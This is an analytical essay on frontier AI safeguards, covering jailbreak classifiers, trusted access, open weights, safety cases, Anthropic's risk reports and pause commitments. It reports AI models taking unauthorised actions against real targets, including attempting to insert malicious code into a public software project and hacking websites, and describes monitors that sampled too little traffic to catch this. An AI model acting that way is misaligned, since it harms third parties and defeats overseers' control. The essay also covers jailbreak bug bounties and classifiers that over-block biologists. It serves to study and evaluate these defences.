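Google DeepMind's 2025 framework contains even less detail about safeguards on use. The company gives examples, such as safety training and misuse filters, and requires a safety case for each critical level the model has reached. An internal governance body must find the case adequate before general release. The three companies use much the same tools, but Google DeepMind is the most specific about security levels, and Anthropic has published the most about what its safeguards consist of.

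### What the safeguards block and what they cost

The best early figures on classifiers that block jailbreaks come from *Constitutional Classifiers*, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2025. Anthropic trains the classifiers on examples generated from a written "constitution" of rules about which content is allowed. With the classifiers, the share of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. The model refused 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary users' requests, and running it took 23.7% more computing power.

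A year later, Anthropic had a design that reduced the extra computation to about 1%. A quick check examines every conversation and sends it to a stronger classifier only when something looks wrong. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.05% produces many more false alarms than catches, because dangerous requests are so rare. Suppose that 10 conversations in a million are dangerous and the classifier catches 9 of them. It also blocks about 500 innocent conversations, or about 55 for every dangerous one it catches. At a rate of 5%, it would block about 50,000. Whether either rate is proportionate depends on how much a false alarm harms the user, which may range from a minute's irritation to a week of lost research.

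Anthropic made false alarms less disruptive in Fable 5 by having a weaker model answer when a classifier fires. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, a figure that includes both correct and mistaken blocks. This average over all users is a poor guide to what biologists experienced, because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that people complained of sessions stopping mid-task and that the blocking became a running joke.

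In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not, so the public version remains unusable for professional drug research. Anthropic defends the broad initial block by saying that a precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. That defence is fair if the choice was between an imprecise safeguard and a late model, but it also means that biologists were blocked partly because of the company's own release schedule.

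Safeguards can also interfere with work unrelated to the danger. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, on a test of command-line work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes the gap to cyber safeguards firing on tasks that involved no hacking. It also notes that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model. If a company sends its riskiest requests to a weaker model, that model needs good defences too.

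Figures on blocked misuse need careful interpretation. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic added a classifier in July that stops one known bypass technique in over 99% of cases. That figure shows little about how well the safeguards will stop new techniques. All but one of the malicious operations that Anthropic (2026) described disrupting between December 2025 and August 2026 used its less capable models. Safeguards on the strongest models may have deterred attackers, but those models had been available for only a few months, and the report could include only the misuse that Anthropic had noticed.

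### One model, different users

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The difference in risk therefore comes entirely from who uses each product and what its safeguards allow.

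Suppose a model has 100 million public users and one in a million would use it for an attack, which makes 100 attackers. A trusted-access programme attracts 10,000 applicants. Attackers have a special reason to apply, so assume they are a hundred times as common among applicants, at one in 10,000. That makes one attacker. If vetting catches nine in ten, the expected number who get in is 0.1, a thousandth of the public figure. Even fairly poor vetting could lower the risk a great deal, mainly because so few people apply.

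Vetting is weakest after a user has been admitted. A hacker who takes over an approved laboratory's account gets its permissions, and an honest applicant may employ a dishonest person. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy has therefore called for both access controls and monitoring for trusted users. Vetting also favours people backed by an institution. An independent security researcher or a small laboratory in a poor country may have a good reason to use the model but nobody to vouch for them.

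In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software. In June it limited Mythos 5 to a similar group and selected biology researchers, according to TechSpot. It has since widened access through separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Under the original plan for Fable 5, an approved biologist would get a version without the biology safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still on, which would limit the damage if Anthropic had misjudged the applicant.

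OpenAI has similar schemes. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, lets individuals verify their identity and companies apply for access for whole teams. Vetted institutions can use a less restricted model for life-science research through a special-access programme.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows how finely a company can adjust safeguards as a model changes. The new model was better at hacking than the last, so Anthropic widened the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had crossed no new threshold in biology, and kept the same safeguards there. It also began letting everyone use the model to find flaws in source code, which defenders need to do before they can fix them. It built Mythos's abilities into Claude Security, a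 product open to all its large business customers, who can use them without direct access to the model.

A company can also withhold a model from the public entirely. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

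### When anyone can download the weights

Almost none of these mitigations work for an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer publishes. Security against theft is pointless because anyone can download the weights. Whoever runs the model can switch off the classifiers, and the developer cannot monitor conversations or suspend accounts. Refusal training stays in the weights, but more training can remove it. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) undid the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. If someone discovers a new danger after release, the developer can publish a safer version but cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

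A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to act before release. It can test what the model could do after an attacker modified it. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version of the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It released the original models after finding that even this version fell short of the High capability threshold in its Preparedness Framework. This is the right test because it measures what people can make of the weights rather than how reliably the original model refuses.

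A developer can also try to keep the dangerous ability out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of small models. The models did as well as before on unrelated tasks, and they still lacked most of the removed knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the same kind of text. But they could still use such information if a user or search tool supplied it in the prompt.

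Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal reduced the improvement by about a sixth, from 57.5 points to 48. The same drop doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

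The result is much weaker than in biology, probably because hacking depends less on particular facts. A model that writes excellent software and reasons well about how programs fail can work out a good deal of hacking on its own. Removing more would probably make the model less useful to programmers and to the defenders who need the same skills.

On the published figures, the removal looks like a sensible first step but too little on its own. It was clearly worth doing as one inexpensive safeguard, and a company following the ALARP rule would have had to do it unless the cost was grossly disproportionate. That rule would also require Moonshot to consider the next measure, such as offering the model only through its own servers until defenders had used it to fix the most serious flaws. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, 12 days after the release. Under a fixed limit, Moonshot would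 have to show that a model that scores 81% is safe to give to everyone permanently, and a fall of 9.5 points does not show that. A company that hosts its model could pair the same score with classifiers and monitoring. With open weights, every user gets whatever ability survives training, so the remaining risk should have to be lower at release.

The best counterargument is that attackers may already be able to get similar help elsewhere, so the marginal risk of release would be small and withholding these weights might mostly hurt defenders who cannot get into a trusted-access programme. That could justify the release, but Moonshot would have to show that the alternatives are as good, as cheap and as free of monitoring as its own model.

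### A fixed list or an argument

Anthropic's first policy fixed the mitigations for each level in advance, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. In October 2024 the company replaced many of the specific ASL-3 measures with descriptions of the results they should achieve. In February 2026 it stopped listing controls for future levels. Under the new version, a developer should instead make "a strong argument" that particular kinds of attacker will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

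Anthropic found lists of required mitigations for future models "overly rigid", and its own classifiers illustrate the problem. A list written in early 2025 might well have required the design that added 23.7% to computing costs. Within a year, a better design added only about 1%. A company bound by the list would have had to keep the worse design or revise its commitment, and frequent revisions make commitments less credible. Lists also encourage people to install the listed measures and stop considering others.

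The biggest drawback of the change is that compliance becomes harder to check. An auditor can find out in an afternoon whether two people must approve access to the weights. But an auditor who has to judge whether an argument is strong needs expertise in weapons, hacking and AI, access to confidential evidence, and enough independence to tell the company that it is wrong. Two competent auditors might also disagree about the same argument.

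Another advantage of a list, as of a threshold, is that people write it before there is a launch date to protect, whereas they write the argument when the model is finished or nearly finished.

One lapse at Anthropic suggests that developers need some checklists to support their safety arguments. In May 2025 the company argued that its ASL-3 safeguards met the required standard. From that month until April 2026, 133 million conversations with contractors ran without the classifiers that guard against biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A good argument should have covered contractors, but a checklist item such as "confirm that the classifiers run on every route into the model" might have caught the gap on the first day.

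Anthropic has kept some checkable promises. It has committed not to weaken its protections against known weapons, which includes keeping its classifiers at least as robust as its first constitutional classifiers. It also publishes a roadmap of dated goals, one of which was to be able by 1 January 2027 to find jailbreaks in its biology classifiers at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company declared this goal complete in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with several months of bounty results.

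The roadmap goals are not hard commitments, though, and Anthropic grades itself on them. Meeting some of them would also be stronger evidence of progress than meeting others. If Anthropic beats the bug bounty, someone else could try to reproduce the result. Anthropic had met an earlier goal, launching the research projects on extreme security, by April 2026, but a company can launch such projects without making its weights any harder to steal.

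## Showing that the remaining risk is low enough

Anthropic used to list safeguards in its policy, but it now asks for "a strong argument" that the safeguards are good enough. Engineers in older dangerous industries have written such arguments, called safety cases, for decades. A safety case consists of a claim (this system is safe enough for this use), evidence (test results, failure records, calculations) and an argument that connects the two. People tend to skip the argument. For example, a test in which a classifier blocked 95% of attacks shows little until someone explains how many attacks to expect, what happens after the other 5% get through, and why the test resembles real attacks.

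### Reactors and aircraft

Britain began licensing nuclear sites after a reactor at Windscale caught fire in 1957, and British nuclear operators must now justify the safety of their plants in writing. The practice spread to North Sea oil after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case to the regulator, because a platform could comply with many detailed rules and still be dangerous as a whole.

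Aircraft designers aim to keep the rate of a failure that would destroy the aircraft below about one per billion flying hours. Nobody can test an aircraft for that long, so designers use the reliability of the parts and the ways they might fail together to argue that the aircraft meets the target.

A safety case can also be worthless. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review found it full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because the type had been in service for 30 years. AI companies face a similar temptation to assume safety, since they write the safety cases for products they want to sell. A poor safety case can still reach the right conclusion, and METR took this view of Anthropic's February argument about automated research.

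### A small case with invented numbers

Suppose a company will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that public access to its model leads to a catastrophic biological attack that would not otherwise have happened. Its safety case might go like this:

1. Fifty people a year try to get sustained help with a known weapon. Each person's whole effort counts as one attempt, however many times they reword a request.
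2. The model's refusal training misses 10% of attempts, and a separate classifier misses 5%.
3. The company notices 80% of successful attempts and cuts the person off before they have learned enough.
4. Of those who get all the help they want, 1 in 1,000 causes a catastrophe.

With no safeguards or monitoring, the chance of catastrophe would be about 5% a year. With them, it depends on whether the two safeguards fail on the same attempts:

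| | Failures are independent | Whatever beats the classifier also beats the refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that get past both | 0.5% | 5% |
| People who get through each year | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Of these, not noticed in time | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Yearly chance of catastrophe | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

The company's limit lies between the two results, so the company may release the model in one case but not the other, even though each safeguard has the same score in both. The last step is the weakest because nobody knows whether the true figure is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and the evidence would have to come from uplift trials and expert judgement.

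### When safeguards fail together

Of the attempts that get past the classifier, let *q* be the share that also get past the refusals. The share of all attempts that get past both is then 5% × *q*. If the failures are independent, *q* is 10%, and if they overlap completely, it is 100%. The invented company stays within its limit as long as *q* is at most 20%.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several safeguards at once. In 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner broke apart, and its fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems. Any one of them could have kept the aircraft controllable, and the designers had considered the loss of all three practically impossible. More than 100 people died in the crash.

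A company can measure the overlap by running the same attempts against each safeguard with the other switched off. If 50 of 1,000 attempts beat the classifier, about 5 of those 50 should also beat the refusals if the safeguards fail independently. If 20 do, *q* is about 40% and the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 5,000, which is over the limit. The test needs many successful attacks to be informative, because with only five, a company could see no overlap a third of the time even if *q* were 20%.

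The design of the safeguards also gives some indication of how often they will fail together. Two classifiers trained on the same examples will probably miss similar attacks, whereas a check on the user's identity doesn't depend on those examples. But a capable attacker who knows about both safeguards will look for a method that beats both, so testing with a random collection of attempts will underestimate how often both fail. Testers therefore need to attack the complete system as well as its parts.

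### How developers test safeguards

Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report relied on a large red-teaming exercise against earlier classifiers, automated tests of the newer ones, and a bug bounty. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes how the bounty works. Approved hackers try to get informative answers to eight harmful biology questions that the classifiers should block, and can earn up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. On average, more than 100 have taken part each month. The company also pays investigators to search hidden parts of the internet for jailbreaks being sold.

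In 2025 Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This claim is unusually easy to check, and by February the company knew of no such jailbreak since the bounty began. The bounty and outside red-teamers had found private ones, most of which seemed to make the model's answers worse. Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, though more slowly than it had hoped. It conceded that the investigators might have found no public ones because they couldn't get into the places where people trade jailbreaks. A hacker who could sell a jailbreak for more than $45,000 would also have a reason to keep it secret.

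Government institutes test the safeguards too. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how Anthropic gives the American and British institutes continuing access and values their knowledge of national security. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the August report that the British institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. A month in which the bounty produces few or no jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards are sound.

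Having two teams search separately can help to estimate how many weaknesses nobody has found. Suppose one team finds 20 and another finds 10, of which 5 are the same. The first team found half of the second team's weaknesses, which suggests that it found about half of all the weaknesses. The total would then be about 40, of which 25 are known and about 15 are not. If both teams mostly find weaknesses that are easy to find, the true total is higher. A company would give outsiders a better idea of its testing by publishing such overlaps than by publishing a count of jailbreaks.

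Adding a stage to a safeguard can also make it worse. Anthropic uses AI monitors to look for dangerous behaviour by its internal agents, and a second stage filters out false alarms before people see the results. According to Mowshowitz, the filter cut false alarms about 185-fold but in two cases discarded most of the real alarms. People then review about 50 cases a week. ai.rud.is reported that a METR employee spent three weeks attacking this system in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

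### The February case for known weapons

The February report makes different arguments for weaker and stronger models. For the weaker ones, Anthropic argues that even someone with full access would get too little help to matter. In its uplift trial, people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The average score was 25% with only the internet, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4 (1.7 times as high), and 63% with Claude Opus 4 (about 2.5 times as high). Opus 4 was below the company's threshold for stronger safeguards, which was 2.8 times, and everyone who used the model still made critical mistakes, but Anthropic did not think this was enough to rule out the danger.

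For Opus 4 and later models of similar or greater ability, the argument that the remaining risk is low enough depends on the safeguards. Anthropic expects a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A useful jailbreak would therefore have to work on many questions and leave the model's ability largely intact, and the testing suggested such jailbreaks were rare. Anthropic also considers seven other routes, including buying a private jailbreak, abusing a trusted customer's account and stealing the weights. It redacted one and judges the rest less likely.

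Even if each route is unlikely to work, the chance that at least one works can be fairly high. If each of the seven routes had a 2% chance of working for a determined group, and the routes were independent, the chance that at least one would work would be about 13%.

The case also depends heavily on the assumption that an attacker would need sustained help. Anthropic admits that it would be less confident in its safeguards if a single session were enough. Mowshowitz thinks one session could matter a great deal, because an attacker may be stuck on one problem. Both are guesses about people whom nobody has studied, but the disagreement shows which assumption most needs testing.

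Anthropic's 2025 plan included slower monitoring of conversations after the fact, but by February the company had made this a lower priority because it had not found the results useful enough to act on. In the invented case above, a company that noticed nothing would face a yearly risk of 1 in 4,000 instead of 1 in 20,000, even with independent safeguards. Anthropic still had other ways to notice jailbreaks, and its 30-day storage of traffic from Fable 5 later added another.

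### The contractors outside the case

In February, Anthropic judged the risk from known weapons to be "very low but not negligible". The contractors who rate and test its models were still working without the biological classifiers at the time, and continued to do so until April. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had this access, that outside companies had vetted them, and that many of those companies could not have stopped even less sophisticated attackers. Anthropic believes such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of them.

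The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It switched off both the classifiers' blocking and their logging, so nobody could review what they would have caught. This was a simple common-cause failure, because the logging was also the means of noticing that the blocking was off.

The February report described a check for this sort of problem. Anthropic regularly sent identical test prompts to its models on its own servers, Amazon's and Google's to confirm that the same content was blocked on all three. But the company later acknowledged that it had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Tests on the three listed environments could not have revealed a problem on those platforms.

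When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written. The search flagged 1,197 conversations, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found nothing clearly concerning, though a handful could have had both harmless and harmful uses. This is fairly good evidence that no contractor was openly building a weapon with Claude's help. The flagged red-teaming conversations also show that the search could find the kind of material it was looking for, though not how much it missed.

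The incident reveals more about the safety case than about the contractors. Anthropic concluded that other gaps it doesn't know about are now more likely, and it retroactively changed its February rating to "low". An argument that lists the routes to a catastrophe depends on that list being complete.

### How the ratings changed

The August report covers the same four kinds of risk:

| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
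|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings ("sabotage" in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible; later revised to low | Low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

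For each risk category, Anthropic considers both its own marginal risk and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Cyberattacks have no separate rating, although cyber incidents were the main reason the misalignment rating rose, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

The most serious of these incidents came from the British institute's tests of Claude Mythos 5, with the usual safeguards removed and internet access deliberately allowed. According to ai.rud.is, the institute ran one challenge 122 times on several models in late July. Models took 19 unauthorised actions against real targets across ten of those runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In one, the model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project.

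Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" and that it had raised the rating because of uncertainty. The Next Web described Claude's own review of the report, which disclosed that the decision was "genuinely contested inside the company". The higher rating was the cautious choice, but it is less reassuring that the company departed from the rating its detailed argument supported, because this suggests that the argument left out something its authors thought important.

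### From eight claims to one word

The misalignment argument is the most formal in the report; *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the other sections are less so. It divides misalignment, meaning that a model computes something its developers would object to, into three types: known problems, unknown problems that affect most of what the model does, and unknown problems that appear only in certain situations. For each type,

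risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Anthropic adds up the three results and supports each factor with qualitative claims. For example, it considers unknown, severe and widespread misalignment "very unlikely", and thinks that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if such misalignment exists. It also makes claims about whether its list of threats is sufficient and whether someone might have made a model misaligned on purpose.

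Two readers may give those words very different meanings that both seem fair. If "very unlikely" means a 1% chance that such misalignment exists, and "somewhat likely" means a 75% chance that safeguards would contain it, the chance that it exists and is not contained is 0.25%. If the words mean 5% and 60%, the chance is 2%, eight times as high.

The factors also depend on one another. Mowshowitz objected that widespread misalignment could exist only if Anthropic's tests had missed it, in which case the safeguards would probably miss it too. The safeguards overlap here too, because Anthropic's monitors are themselves Claude models and might share a blind spot with the model they watch. Anthropic's "somewhat likely" already allows for some of this dependence, but Mowshowitz thinks it should allow for more.

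He also pointed out that Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". The overall risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so if "low" means the same thing throughout, the overall rating could not have been "very low".

The evidence on monitoring is too weak to support the argument. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, the model had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs and hacked real websites in three incidents, and the company noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. ai.rud.is reported that the monitor sampled only 0.2% of the type of traffic in which the cyber incidents behind the higher rating occurred. If an incident takes 100 steps and the monitor samples each independently at that rate, it has about an 18% chance of sampling at least one.

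### Whether the benefits are worth it

Anthropic concluded in February that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because the risks were low and staying at the frontier let it do useful things, mainly putting AI to especially beneficial uses, making safety practices practical for others to adopt, and informing the world about AI. It reached the same conclusion in August. By then its examples included giving Mythos Preview to defenders before the public and supporting some safety laws.

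These benefits mostly come from having a careful company among the leaders, so they depend on what the other companies would do without it. Mowshowitz saw some merit in them but doubted that Anthropic could judge the matter objectively. The report also does not measure the benefits in a way that allows comparison with the harm.

The February report cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. If Anthropic's models added a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a disaster that size, the expected damage would be $16 billion a year. At 1 in a million, it would be $16 million a year. Both chances could be called low, but the benefits needed to justify the first would be a thousand times as large.

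### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

Under OpenAI's safety framework, staff write a Safeguards Report for a model that has reached a threshold. An internal advisory group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leaders decide. The public gets a shorter account in the system card that accompanies a new model. The framework does at least link each kind of claim to evidence. For example, OpenAI can use red-teaming results to support a claim that users cannot get dangerous help from a model.

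Google DeepMind submits its safety cases to its internal governance body, and what it publishes with its models is mostly about whether they have reached a critical level. Outsiders can therefore learn more about how dangerous the company thinks a model is than about why it trusts the safeguards.

Neither framework calls for a regular public rating of the combined risk from all the company's models, including those used only in-house. Anthropic's reports give much more information about this risk. They cover the contractor gap, for example, which a system card for a single model could easily leave out. But GovAI cautioned that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

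### Words or numbers

Anthropic has never set a limit against which to judge "low". Mowshowitz noted that neither "low" nor "very low" has a strict definition, and ai.rud.is considered the ratings the least interesting thing in the August report. The ratings are also too coarse to show much change in risk. Anthropic (2025) called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 "very low, but not completely negligible". Although the risk had risen by April 2026, Anthropic's rating in another assessment was still "Very low, but higher than for previous models."

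The best defense of not putting a number on the remaining risk is that a number would be worse. Nobody has data on how often AI systems betray their developers, so a figure such as 0.03% would reflect a few people's opinions while looking like a measurement. Journalists would repeat it without the caveats. A company with a numerical limit would also be tempted to adjust its guesses until the total fell just below the limit.

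These are good objections to a single precise figure, but a company can instead attach a range of probabilities to each term it uses for likelihood. American intelligence agencies do this, partly because of a 1951 estimate that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". The analysts who had agreed on that phrase turned out to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. Under the agencies' current standard, "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. Anthropic presumably means something far smaller when it uses the phrase about severe misalignment, but it hasn't said so.

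Anthropic has published probability ranges for novel weapons, the threat it calls inherently uncertain. By Mowshowitz's account, it puts the chance that a given well-resourced group tries to make one at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon within a decade at 5% to 20%. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The overall estimates he quotes, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, are ten times as high at both ends, which is consistent with there being ten such groups.

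The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, so it is clearly not a measurement, but it is still useful. It allowed Mowshowitz to object that the chance of use looked far too low. Readers can also compare it with HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for major industrial accidents. The high end, about 1 in 500 a year, is ten times that limit, and the low end is a fortieth of it. The comparison is rough because the estimates seem to cover the whole danger, not only Claude's part in it. Anthropic has much more evidence about known weapons, including uplift trials and thousands of hours of red-teaming, but for those it has published only a word, not a numerical range.

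## Halting, and what competitors do

When no safeguard brings a model's risk low enough, proportionate mitigation requires the company to halt the model's release or training. Halting is the most reliable mitigation for the company's own model, and usually the most expensive. Holding back a release keeps the model from the public, but outsiders can still steal it and staff can still misuse it. Not training the model avoids those risks too, but researchers may find better methods during the delay and eventually train a stronger model than the one they postponed.

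A halt also doesn't directly affect competitors' models. In February 2026 Anthropic gave this as its main reason for withdrawing a promise it had been the first to make.

### How the promise changed

Anthropic's first policy promised only indirectly to pause training. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models' abilities outran the safety procedures. Eight months after that policy, paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments made the promise explicit and extended it to deployment and to every signatory. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate protections.

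Anthropic's own promise always had an exception for the behaviour of others, and GovAI traced how it changed between versions. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. In the second version, it applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent mitigations. Anthropic might then lower its own mitigations, and would put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. Paragraph IV has no such exception, so a company that used Anthropic's clause could have followed its own policy and still broken the Seoul promise.

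Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separated what the company plans to do regardless of others from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. GovAI described this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong mitigations and could relax them if competitors were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The two rules might often give the same result if everyone knew exactly what every company was doing, but companies know little about each other's safeguards. When the evidence is unclear, Anthropic keeps the mitigations it starts from, which are now the weaker ones.

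PC Gamer reported that Anthropic had removed explicit references to pausing. In April the company then added that it may pause even where none of its specific commitments requires it. In the July version of the policy, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing", but a promise only to consider something is hard to break. GovAI found it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even the modest commitments it still makes unconditionally.

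### Three promises that depend on competitors

Most of what remains of the promise to halt is in Appendix A of Anthropic's July policy. A "highly capable" model here means one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to | To require a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, and to delay as needed for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
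| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make a strong argument of that kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

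The third promise resembles HSE's reliance on good practice, except that a competitor rather than a regulator shows what is practicable. GovAI thought the promise valuable because it encourages companies to compete on safety.

The first two promises don't cover the most likely situation. If Anthropic and two competitors are a few months apart and one competitor is careless, the first promise doesn't apply because Anthropic has no clear lead. The second doesn't apply because the careless competitor can't make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic has therefore not promised to delay anything, however dangerous its own model is. Even when one of the promises should apply, Anthropic may not be able to tell. It concedes that it will often lack the information and will have to use its best judgement.

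A separate procedure covers decisions that depend on marginal risk. Anthropic might conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but that its own models add little to the risk from others. If it relies partly on that argument to go ahead, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how much the comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what the company has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

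Requiring approval from both the board and the trust makes it harder for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who normally make the decision, to proceed quietly with a dangerous model. But the trust elects most of the board, so the two approvals are not fully independent. The procedure also gives the company a reason to rate risks as low, because it can then proceed without the argument that requires the approvals.

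### Competitors in other companies' frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is more like Anthropic's old policy. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protections. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

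These conditions require more than a rumour about a rival's plans. Yet the condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as the rest of the industry becomes less careful. If a careless company has already made a dangerous ability widely available, another model with the same ability may add little risk. A company can also be slightly more careful than its least careful rival and still end up with poor safeguards.

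Google DeepMind may consider competitors' models only when judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In early 2025 it had also warned that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, a broader reservation than OpenAI's.

Meta instead builds the comparison with competitors into its threshold. A model reaches Meta's top risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. It probably wouldn't meet that test if a rival's product would serve an attacker just as well, so a competitor's release could keep Meta's model below the threshold. OpenAI would have to announce that it was relaxing its safeguards, but Meta could conclude that its strictest safeguards did not apply to the model.

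### The case against stopping alone

The public is exposed to the combined risk from all developers. If the most careful one stops, its customers, staff and investors can move to companies with weaker protections, which then set the pace for everyone. The careful company also loses access to the newest models, which it needs for its safety research, and probably loses some influence over governments. In Anthropic's view, the world could end up less safe than if the company had carried on.

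Anthropic's account of its own experience in biology suggests that a halt could be an unclear warning to others. Its models had passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time the trial ended. A company that halts on such evidence can say only that it cannot rule out a danger. If its rivals carry on and nothing terrible happens for a year, people may take its next warning less seriously.

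No single company can yet achieve some mitigations, such as RAND's SL5 security, by itself either. A company that promised to reach that standard alone before going further might have to stop for years.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, published a detailed defence of it. According to GovAI's summary, Anthropic reasoned in part that the old promise distorted the company's judgement. If admitting that a model had reached a threshold could mean a pause, the company had a strong motive to decide that the model hadn't. With less at stake, the company might be more honest about the danger.

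In June 2026 Anthropic applied the same reasoning to a pause of the whole field, according to Quartz (2026). A single laboratory that stopped would only change who leads. A credible slowdown would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. This is hard because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and a laboratory that cheated could take the lead.

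GovAI saw three options for a company in this position. The company could keep the promise and pause. It could keep the promise but use the exception for competitors, which would tempt it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. GovAI preferred the third option because it doubted that Anthropic would have paused.

### What critics say about the argument

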